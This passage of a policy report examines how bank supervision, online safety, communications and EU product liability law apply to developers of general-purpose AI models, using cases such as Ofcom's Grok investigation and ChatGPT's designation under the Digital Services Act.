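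Congress wrote the Act when banks were starting to send their paperwork to outside processing centres. The services it lists include sorting cheques, calculating interest and preparing statements, along with other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A model that reads loan applications and posts the results to a bank's records is doing clerical work in any ordinary sense. It is less clear that the description covers a model that writes the bank's software or helps its lawyers with research. A developer could also argue that it supplies a general tool, and that the bank performs the service by using it.

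The agencies have long used the Act to examine companies that process payments and run banks' core systems, and in 2019 Federal Reserve examiners also visited an Amazon cloud site in Virginia. The agencies are not known to have examined a model developer under the Act. Since 2022 a related rule has required suppliers covered by the Act to warn their bank customers as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that seriously disrupts services for four hours or more.

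Bank regulators' power to examine suppliers covers only work done for banks. The federal regulator of credit unions, which are cooperative lenders, lost its equivalent authority at the end of 2001. So if a credit union and a bank buy the same model for the same task, only the bank's regulator can examine the developer.

For now, American and European regulators seem to be putting their questions to banks. In October 2026 they were asking about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). Questioning banks is the quickest way to learn how they use AI, but banks can pass on only what the developers have told them.

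### A model developer under the criteria

Suppose twelve large banks pay a developer directly for access to its model. How they use the model matters more than how much they pay. If their staff use it to summarise meetings, a one-day outage would be a nuisance. If all twelve use it to decide which payments to hold as suspected fraud, the same outage could delay wages and house purchases across the country, or let through a large amount of fraud. The case for overseeing the developer under the UK test would be strong only if the banks used its model for payments.

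Under DORA the authorities would also ask how easily the banks could replace the model. A bank can redirect its software to a rival's model in an afternoon, but it would have to repeat its tests, and instructions written for one model often work less well with another. The case for designating the developer is weaker when banks keep a second model tested and ready, because they could then switch quickly if the developer failed.

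The banks may instead buy the same model through one of the designated cloud companies. Amazon's cloud, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude. The cloud company usually runs the model on its own machines, so the banks may still be able to use it if the developer's servers fail. For outages, then, the critical supplier is the cloud company. If the regulators treat model hosting as one of its material services, they can ask how it manages the risk that the developer withdraws the model or goes out of business.

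DORA counts indirect reliance, so the authorities could add the banks that reach the model through Amazon to those that buy it from the developer. The criteria HM Treasury sets out do not mention indirect supply. They refer to the number and type of firms to which the company "provides services", which fits a direct sale better. A developer that sells mainly through cloud companies might therefore look less important to the UK authorities than to the EU ones, even if the same share of banks depended on its model.

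| Question | Banks buy from the developer | Banks buy through a designated cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | The developer | Usually the cloud company |
| What happens if the developer's servers fail? | The service stops | The service may continue |
| Could the developer meet the UK test? | Yes, if essential services depend on the model | Uncertain, because its supply to banks is indirect |
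| Could the developer meet the DORA criteria? | Yes, especially if the model is hard to replace | Yes, because indirect reliance counts |
| Which companies can supervisors question under these regimes before they designate the developer? | The banks | The banks and the cloud company |
| Who can correct a fault in the model itself? | The developer | The developer |

The last row is the same for both routes, which is the weakness of relying on the cloud company. The company can keep the model running, restore it after an attack and give banks notice of a new version. But if the model wrongly treats payments to one country as suspicious, the company can report the fault or stop offering the model but cannot retrain it.

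Real supply chains are often longer. The saver's pension provider may buy its retirement planner from a software firm, which pays a cloud company for a model that a fourth company trained. The provider's contract names only the software firm. Business Quarter notes that financial firms have to consider their dependence on the underlying developer in such cases, but a provider can do that only if the software firm discloses whose model it uses. Several providers could buy planners from different firms and discover during an outage that all the planners run on the same model.

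Thirty banks that download the same open model and run their own copies have no common server that can fail, but they still share the model's faults. If the model has a blind spot for a certain type of fraud, all thirty banks have it. Their supervisors could find the pattern by comparing results across banks, which is the kind of monitoring Mills wants the FCA to build.

### What designation would not control

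Designating a developer would let supervisors demand documents directly from the company and test its crisis plans. It would not let them approve a training run, choose the training data or require the developer to remove a dangerous ability from its model. The rules on controlling changes come closest to such powers. Under them, a designated developer might have to warn banks before it replaced a model and show that the replacement would not interrupt their services, which would help the pension provider that has to repeat its tests.

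It is less clear whether a model that works but gives worse answers has suffered a "disruption". Mills groups model degradation with outages and security breaches as a shared risk. If a new version suddenly stopped recognising fraud, the regulators could reasonably treat that as a failure of the service. A small decline would be much harder to bring within the rules, because a service can run normally by every measure of operational resilience even if an update makes the retirement planner slightly too willing to endorse transfers.

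Designation would not give a regulator control over who gets a model either. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in software, to about forty mostly American organisations while the European Central Bank was pressing the banks it supervises to prepare for attacks using such tools. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes that DORA gives European authorities no right of access to the model. An overseer could ask a designated developer how it protects its banking customers, but could not order it to supply banks with a model or to withhold one from everyone else.

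Harm to individual customers is also outside the main purpose of these regimes. The saver's loss of his guaranteed pension through bad advice does not threaten financial stability, and even ten thousand such losses might not. If the advice came from the developer's own app, the developer was not supplying a financial firm, so the UK regulators' powers over critical third parties would not cover that conversation, even if the Treasury had designated the developer for its sales to banks.

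### Mills's request for wider powers

Mills recommends that the FCA consider, as a long-term measure, asking the government to strengthen its powers under the critical third party regime to cover more than systemic risks. He is concerned that general-purpose tools may come to offer the economic equivalent of a regulated service without carrying on a regulated activity.

He does not draft a new test, and the government could widen the regime in two ways. It could lower the threshold, so that the Treasury could designate a supplier whose failure would hurt many customers without endangering the financial system. Or it could keep the threshold and widen the duties, so that a designated developer was responsible for the quality of its model's output as well as its availability. A lower threshold would bring in more companies, but the regulators would still be asking them about outages. Wider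 duties would do more for the pension provider, because the FCA could then take a fault it had found at several firms directly to the developer.

There are good reasons to hesitate. The Treasury can designate a company without a vote in Parliament, which is easier to accept while the power covers only a few suppliers and one subject. Developers would object that the FCA was regulating the quality of a product with thousands of uses because some of its customers are banks. Regulators have only just begun to oversee four cloud companies, and they have no experience of judging a model's answers from the developer's side.

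A wider regime would still depend on whether a company supplies financial firms, so it would do more for the pension provider's customers than for people who ask a chatbot on their own. Mills's proposal for rules on designated activities is a better fit for those chatbot users.

Some of what Mills wants does not need new powers. He recommends that the FCA and other authorities consider a joint plan for AI incidents that affect several firms, with agreed thresholds for escalation, defined roles and rehearsals. He thinks existing institutions could largely deliver it. Regulators could invite a developer to a rehearsal, but they could not use the critical third party rules to make it attend until the Treasury designates it.

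## Communications and online safety regulation

Laws on communications and online safety mostly regulate particular types of service, such as telephone networks, broadcasters, social networks, search engines and websites that host other people's files. A general-purpose model is a file of parameters, so it is none of these. A chatbot that runs on the model may count as one of them, depending on what else the product does. For example, if a patient asks a chatbot about her painkiller, the regulator's power over that conversation can depend on whether the chatbot searched the web before it answered.

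The distinction affects many people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use AI chatbots, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers user-to-user services, where people can encounter what other users post, as well as search services and services that publish pornography. It applies to foreign companies if their services have links with the UK (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Providers of user-to-user and search services must assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to reduce it and protect children from harmful material.

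In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) explained how these categories apply to chatbots. The Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. An image the chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally in scope only if users can share it with one another on the service or if it is pornographic. If it is pornographic, the provider must check users' ages.

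A chatbot is a search service if it answers the patient's question by looking up kidney guidance on several medical sites, but not if it answers from its parameters alone. This is an odd result, because the second chatbot gives her no sources to check. A developer can bring its chatbot under the Act by adding web search or group chats.

Neither chatbot's provider would have to answer to Ofcom for the dose itself, because the Act's main duties concern illegal content and content that is harmful to children, and a mistaken dose for an adult is neither. The saver has a slightly better argument, because the Act's priority offences include giving financial advice without permission and unlawful financial promotion. If his chatbot's advice amounted to either offence, a provider covered by the Act would have to deal with it as illegal content. But the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside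 its remit, so Ofcom would have to disagree with the FCA to use that argument.

The rules on pornography can apply to a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. Ofcom has opened an investigation into whether children could see pornographic content on Novi Ltd's companion chatbot without an effective age check, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks*. Novi is under investigation because it operates the chatbot, regardless of who trained the model.

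### The Grok investigation

Grok is available as an account on X and as a separate service from xAI. After reports that people were using the Grok account to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and a week later opened an investigation into X's Irish company, which runs the social network. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, including properly assessing the risk of illegal content and preventing people from encountering it.

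Ofcom considered investigating xAI as well, but concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The duties of a user-to-user service apply on X because Grok's images appear among users' posts, but in the standalone service the same model could make the same illegal image for one person without triggering those duties. Ofcom could still look at whether xAI had complied with the age-check rules for pornography, and it continued to demand answers from the company. The data protection regulator did not face the same limit and opened an inquiry into both X and xAI.

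Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information from X and then ran its own tests of the service. In February it announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would examine X and Grok over two months using Ofcom-managed accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the investigation found Grok was still producing sexualised images when prompted, even when the user had said that the person shown did not consent.

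On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case against X to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It had found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X, and X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no finding on the children's duties it set aside. Nine months after opening the investigation, it had not issued even a provisional decision, though it planned another update before the end of the year.

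If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service, but the legal threshold is high. Indonesia and Malaysia moved faster and blocked Grok, while India sent X a formal notice about its duties as a platform, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. A block cuts off the service in one country but leaves the model unchanged elsewhere.

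### Britain's new power over AI services

The Grok case persuaded the government to close the gap, but Parliament disagreed over how. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains that on 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, an offence that would have applied directly to upstream developers. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and MPs rejected the criminal offence in April, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a minister telling MPs that a power to amend the Act would remove any ambiguity over services like Grok.

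The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with the use of "AI services" to commit serious offences. An AI service is any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, in whole or in part, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports that one critic objected to such wide-ranging powers before the Act passed. The objection has force, since ministers can now change parts of a major statute through regulations, which Parliament cannot normally amend.

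The definition no longer depends on web search or sharing, and it may cover more than chatbots. A developer that sells access to its model through an API runs an internet service that produces AI-generated content, so ministers could place duties on the developer even when another company runs the chatbot. They could instead limit the duties to the company that deals with the public.

The government has not yet decided which AI services new regulations should cover or what to require of them. On 8 December 2026, DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on both questions. The consultation includes image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Until those regulations take effect, Ofcom's position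 on one-to-one chatbots remains as it was in February 2026.

The regulations will also have to define when a chatbot's answer is illegal. Many offences depend on intent. Encouraging suicide, for example, is a crime only if the person means to encourage it. Under the existing Act, the relevant state of mind for content from an automated tool is that of whoever may be assumed to control the tool. A developer does not normally intend its chatbot to encourage suicide, so a strict reading could leave a dangerous conversation outside the definition of illegal content. A test that ignored intent might cover novels and news reports that the chatbot wrote on request.

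Two other new rules do not depend on the type of service. The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images. According to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets models that someone has optimised for that purpose. It therefore covers such a model even when its weights are downloaded to a private computer. It does not appear to cover a general-purpose model that can be misused but that nobody has made or adapted for the purpose. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers restrict children's access to particular internet services or features, and the government's consultation on using this power asked about minimum ages and time limits for chatbots.

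### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates "intermediary services", which transmit or store information for other people, and imposes its strictest duties on very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission must designate a service before those duties apply, and a service is eligible if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population.

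OpenAI reported about 41 million users for ChatGPT search in early 2025, just below the threshold. The figure rose to 120 million that October, and averaged 159.1 million a month over the six months to March 2026. These figures cover only search use, which OpenAI confirmed, according to PYMNTS. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service in the top tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

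The legal argument for the designation is that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query in any form, and ChatGPT does this when it searches the web. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to prompts, including by searching. Before the decision, the legal scholar Joan Barata objected in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are search. He thought the law should distinguish tools that help people search from tools that write elaborate answers of their own.

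The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that it is a mixture of search engine and platform, because users can also build and share custom versions of the chatbot. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, warns that the platform label would have suggested that a model's answers are other people's content, for which a platform is protected from liability. The label alone would not have settled that point, because the protection covers information that users provide, and the answer about the painkiller comes from OpenAI's model.

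The scope of ChatGPT's DSA designation is disputed. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, says the designation should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Even if the decision covers only search, OpenAI must assess risks from the service's "related systems", and the paper argues that the chat function may be one of them.

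Their argument is persuasive for the risk assessment. The same model usually writes the answer whether or not it has searched first, so OpenAI could hardly assess the risks of answers that use search without learning about those that don't. The argument is weaker as a basis for ordering OpenAI to change how ChatGPT behaves in conversations that involve no search. The designation also lets the Commission investigate the functions behind the service and any related system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. The Commission can therefore ask about the model before it is settled how far its powers to order changes extend.

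OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks that OpenAI must assess and reduce, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, children, elections and public security. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaches.

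These duties fit the patient's problem better than Britain's do, because they cover more than illegal content. One wrong dose would not prove a breach. But if ChatGPT's search answers regularly recommended too much painkiller to people with weak kidneys, OpenAI would have to treat that as a risk to health and take reasonable steps to reduce it, which could include changing the model or the sources it relies on. Unlike a medical device regulator, the Commission would not first have to show that OpenAI intended ChatGPT for a medical purpose.

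The designation could also affect competition law. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is no longer far-fetched that the Commission might name OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, if the company meets the Act's tests.

The Digital Services Act can reach other models through services that the Commission has already designated. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it were part of a social network, as Grok is. The Commission opened its own investigation into Grok on X in January 2026. In such cases the platform must address the risks of the model it has built in. The distinction between platform and developer may not matter much for X and xAI, which have the same owner, but a platform that bought its chatbot from an independent developer might only be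 able to restrict the model or stop using it.

A chatbot that does not search, or that has fewer users, falls outside the top tier. The Commission has proposed a KIDS Act that would directly cover both companion and general conversational chatbots. It would require child-safety testing and limit designs that make children emotionally dependent. Morrison Foerster does not expect the act to be adopted before 2028 (*European Digital Compliance*, 2026).

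### The US Federal Communications Commission

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates interstate communication by wire and radio under the Communications Act of 1934. Its strongest powers are over telephone companies and users of the airwaves. In 1991, Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent.

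In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them therefore generally need consent, and people who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

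The FCC needed no new statute because the law described the call and did not mention the technology behind the voice. But the law places the duty on the caller. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle. The FCC is not known to have acted against the company whose software cloned the voice.

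The Supreme Court also held in June 2025 that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act, including this ruling, when people sue under it. A judge would probably still regard a synthetic voice as artificial, but would have to reach that conclusion independently.

It is much less clear whether the FCC can make rules for model developers. The Communications Act defines an "information service" as offering a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" and otherwise using information via telecommunications, which seems to fit a chatbot. But Congress put few duties on information services, and the FCC can regulate them only where this helps it carry out a responsibility the Act gives it elsewhere. In 2010 a federal appeals court stopped the FCC from controlling how Comcast managed its internet traffic because the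 agency could not identify such a responsibility.

An older case is a closer analogy to models. In 2003 the FCC required makers of digital televisions to include technology that limited copying. The same appeals court struck down the rule in 2005 because it governed what televisions did after receiving the broadcast, while the FCC's power covered the transmission. A developer could similarly argue that a model is outside that power because it produces its answer before any network carries the answer to the patient. If the hospital runs downloaded weights in its own building, there may be no interstate transmission.

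The FCC has become involved because the White House wants to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered its chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. But an agency usually cannot override state law in a field it has no power to regulate. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied that principle to the FCC, which had tried to block states from making their own rules on internet access.

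The argument for FCC authority is stronger where a state AI law stops a telephone company from using AI to run its network. The Communications Act lets the FCC override state rules that effectively prohibit a company from offering telecommunications, and such a law might have that effect. Overriding it would protect telephone companies, but it would not give the FCC a general power to set standards for developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The FCC is not known to have adopted a disclosure standard for AI models.

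### Australia's codes and standards

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 avoids the gap in Britain's law by covering "designated internet services", a broader category that includes most websites and apps that do not fit a more specific one such as social media. A chatbot can qualify even if it does not search the web or let users share its answers. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers codes written by industry and can impose a binding standard where a code is inadequate.

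An Australian standard in force since December 2024 covers two kinds of AI service. The first is a "high impact generative AI" service, which can produce material such as child sexual abuse images and lacks safeguards that make the risk immaterial. Its provider must work to prevent people from generating that material. The second is a "model distribution platform", a website where people can get models that others have uploaded. Its provider must have terms that prohibit unlawful uses and must act when users break them. Companies that breach the standard risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

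The regulator has used both categories. In November 2025 it announced that a company had withdrawn its "nudify" services, which create fake naked images of real people, from Australia after an official warning. It also announced that Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, had changed its terms worldwide. People who upload models there must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use the models to make child abuse or pro-terror material.

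Hugging Face's new terms show how a rule for a distributor can indirectly affect an upstream developer. Australia put the duty on the site, which passed part of it by contract to whoever uploads a model. The developer may be in a country with no such law. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators look at the whole chain leading to a harm and use constraints that already exist along it. A website that many developers need is a good example of such a constraint.

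Since March 2026, further codes have required companion chatbots and similar services to keep sexual, self-harm and suicide material away from children, including by checking ages. In October 2025, the regulator used its information powers to ask four companion chatbot companies how they protected children.

Australia's approach has limits too. The standard classifies a service that supplies ready-made models for businesses to build into their own products as an enterprise service, which has lighter duties. The codes concentrate on sexual, violent and extremist material, and do not cover medical dosing or pension advice.

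### Operators, platforms and bare models

The table shows which company each law can reach on the three routes, leaving aside the UK regulations that ministers have yet to write.

| Law | Developer's own app | Integrator's product, paid access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | The developer, if the app searches, lets users share or can generate pornography | The integrator, on the same conditions | Whoever uses the copy to run a covered service |
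| EU Digital Services Act | The developer, for a search function; the strictest duties apply only after designation | The integrator or the platform that adds the model | The site that hosts the files, mainly for illegal content |
| US communications law | Usually nobody | The caller or telephone company, if the product makes calls | The caller or telephone company |
| Australian codes and standards | The developer, with duties that depend on risk | Mainly the integrator | The distribution site, and whoever runs a service with the copy |

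These laws reach an upstream developer most directly through its own app, because the developer is also the operator. OpenAI is answerable under the Digital Services Act because it runs ChatGPT. If another company ran ChatGPT on OpenAI's model, that company would have been designated instead.

When an integrator runs the service, Ofcom and the Commission would look first to the integrator. But the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand information from anyone who appears to have what it needs, including companies that provide no regulated service. Ofcom could ask a developer how it tests for child abuse images, but it would still have to order the integrator to correct any fault.

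Once a model's weights have been downloaded, the regulator can act only against the companies that distribute the files or publish the output. An order to a hosting site can make a dangerous model harder to find, but a person who runs a copy at home and doesn't share the output is not providing a service to anyone. If that person later posts an illegal image made with the model on a social network, the network has to remove it, but the same law places no duty on the model's developer, even if the developer could have trained the model to refuse.

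## Who answers for harm along the supply chain

When a regulator can act only against the hospital or bank that used a model, private law determines whether companies further up the supply chain bear any of the cost. A hospital that compensates a patient can try to recover the money from its software firm, which can then pursue the developer. The patient can also sue the hospital, the software firm or the developer directly. A lawsuit may reach a developer that no sector statute covers, because the court does not have to find that the developer falls within a regulator's remit.

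### From the patient back to the developer

Suppose a hospital in the EU runs a dosing assistant that a health-software firm built on a general-purpose model it pays to access. The assistant lists the full daily dose of a painkiller as safe for a patient with weak kidneys. A doctor prescribes that dose, and the patient's kidneys fail.

The hospital owes the patient competent care, and it normally has to pay if a careful doctor would have noticed the AI assistant's mistake. But if the assistant had been right for two years and the dose looked ordinary, the doctor may have done nothing wrong, and a negligence claim against the hospital would then fail. Greater reliability therefore makes it harder to blame a tool's users for a rare mistake.

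The software firm owes the hospital the product it promised in their contract. It has no contract with the patient, but it owes her reasonable care and, under product liability law, may have to compensate her for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful.

The developer owes the firm whatever their contract provides, which is usually little. It may also owe the patient a duty of care. Since Donoghue v Stevenson in 1932, English law has accepted that a manufacturer can be liable to a consumer it never dealt with. The duty is clearest when nobody could have examined the product before it reached the consumer. A developer would reply that the firm could test the model and that device law required the firm to test the finished product. The patient would also have to show how a reasonable developer handles painkiller doses, and there is no agreed standard for that.

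An investigator cannot tell from the wrong answer alone which company caused it. The model may have failed to use her kidney results, or the firm's software may never have requested them. The hospital's records system may have sent a result from before she fell ill. Repeating the question may not help, because a model can answer differently each time and the developer may have replaced the version that was running. The investigator would need the question, the firm's hidden instructions, the model version and the original answer, and perhaps no single company kept all four.

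### Contracts that pass the risk down

Under their standard business terms, developers commonly supply a model as is, without promising accurate answers, and cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Some also require the customer to cover the developer's costs if somebody sues over the customer's product. If the firm pays €40,000 a year for access and a court awards the patient €600,000, the firm or its insurer would have to pay at least €560,000 under such a cap.

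The firm may use similar terms with the hospital, and a deployer may use them with its own customers. JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Under English law, a business cannot exclude its liability to a victim for death or injury caused by negligence, but two companies can generally agree which of them ultimately pays.

A cap on the developer's liability is easier to defend when the customer can check what it is buying. But a firm that uses a general-purpose model accepts the risk of a model it did not train and, like device makers and banks, knows little about how the developer tested it.

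The UK government's 2023 white paper conceded that it was unclear how legal responsibility should fall across the AI supply chain, but did not change the law. A year later, the government's consultation response said that existing rules often apply where organisations deploy AI, and that those organisations may be badly placed to identify or reduce the risks. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned that in some cases nobody would be liable for harm done by an AI system.

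British product liability law is a poor substitute. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, and it is doubtful whether it covers software delivered over the internet. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act. For now, a patient in Manchester may have to prove that somebody was careless, while a patient in Munich with the same injury may need to prove only that the product was defective.

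### Software under the EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives the patient in Munich this advantage. It applies to products that companies first supply or use commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products, but an update that substantially changes one can bring it under the new rules.

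Each member state has to pass its own law to give the directive effect. Germany did so in October, but Austria still had only a draft on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive itself against a private company, so Austrian claimants may have to use the old law in the meantime.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its preamble applies this to software whether it runs on the user's device or on remote servers, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book.

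That exclusion probably does not cover a wrong dose from the dosing assistant, though the EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide the point. A developer could argue that a wrong dose on a screen is just bad information, citing a 2021 ruling under the old directive. The court held that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. But the newspaper accurately printed what its columnist wrote, whereas the assistant produced the mistake by running, and the preamble expressly covers damage that software causes "through its execution".

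A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses as well as its intended one, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A policy against clinical use may keep a developer outside medical device law, but it is a weaker defence against product liability if it is well known that patients ask the model about medicines. Courts will still have to decide what rate of wrong doses in a model's answers makes it defective.

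### When the model is a component

The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. A component can be software, or a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model accessed through an API fits at least one of these descriptions. The patient can therefore sue both the firm and the developer, and a court can hold each liable for the whole sum.

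No contract can reduce what either company owes her. A cap may still affect what the firm can recover from the developer afterwards. The directive mostly leaves that recovery to national law, but it protects very small software companies whose customers have agreed not to seek reimbursement. Germany's draft left that rule out because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

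The developer's best defence is that the fault lies in the finished product's design or the firm's instructions. This defence may succeed if the firm told the model to answer in one sentence and never ask for test results. It is much weaker if the model had the patient's current kidney results and did not use them. Developers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but they have long known that their models make confident mistakes. Freeman and colleagues note that Finland's draft does not allow this defence.

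A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this argument when the defect was caused by a software update within its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This should make it harder for a developer to escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later, if it changed the model after the firm had finished testing.

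| Route | Who may owe the patient compensation | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer, as manufacturer | Whether a wrong answer is a defect or mere information |
| Firm's product, paid access | The firm as manufacturer and the developer as maker of a component | Whether the model or the firm's design caused the defect |
| Hospital's own tool, downloaded weights | The hospital, as maker of a product for its own use, and possibly the developer | Whether the developer released the weights commercially |

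Liability for downloaded weights is difficult to assign because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a firm puts such software into a commercial product, the firm is liable for the software's defects and the original developers are not. A large company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service would struggle to call the release non-commercial, even though it charges nothing for the weights. Some popular model licences also restrict use, which makes it doubtful that those models are open source.

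A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too. It can avoid liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part it did not change. That defence was designed for refurbished machines, and a company that fine-tunes a model may struggle to use it because fine-tuning can alter parameters throughout the model.

### Evidence and presumptions

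The patient must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which may include documents that the defendant has to compile for the case. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

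The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury.

The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure. The patient then needs to show only that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused her injury. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity required. Under the preamble, she does not have to explain how the model works. Both companies can try to rebut the presumptions.

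The directive's disclosure rules give the patient a reason to sue the developer as well as the firm. A defendant has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If she sues only the firm, it may truthfully answer that it has never seen the developer's test results.

### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. The saver whose planner wrongly advised him to give up a guaranteed pension has no claim under it, and neither does a borrower whom a model unfairly rejects. They would have to rely on other law, such as contract, negligence, financial regulation or equality law.

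In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of these people. It would have given claimants who had to prove fault easier access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, but a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. The AI Act provides for fines and safety duties, but it does not compensate the saver or the borrower.

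### What a developer must tell an integrator

The AI Act addresses the software firm's lack of information. Since August 2025 it has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that intend to build those models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must help the firm understand what the model can and cannot do and meet its own legal duties. It covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the technical means of integrating it and the kinds of training data used. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice normally promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days.

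This information is useful but general. A firm may learn that the developer trained the model partly on medical text, but not how often the model makes errors about painkillers for people with weak kidneys. The developer can withhold trade secrets, and the duty to share information does not cover most models released under free and open-source licences with public weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) finds that developers' knowledge is limited too, since they cannot predict every modification that other companies will make.

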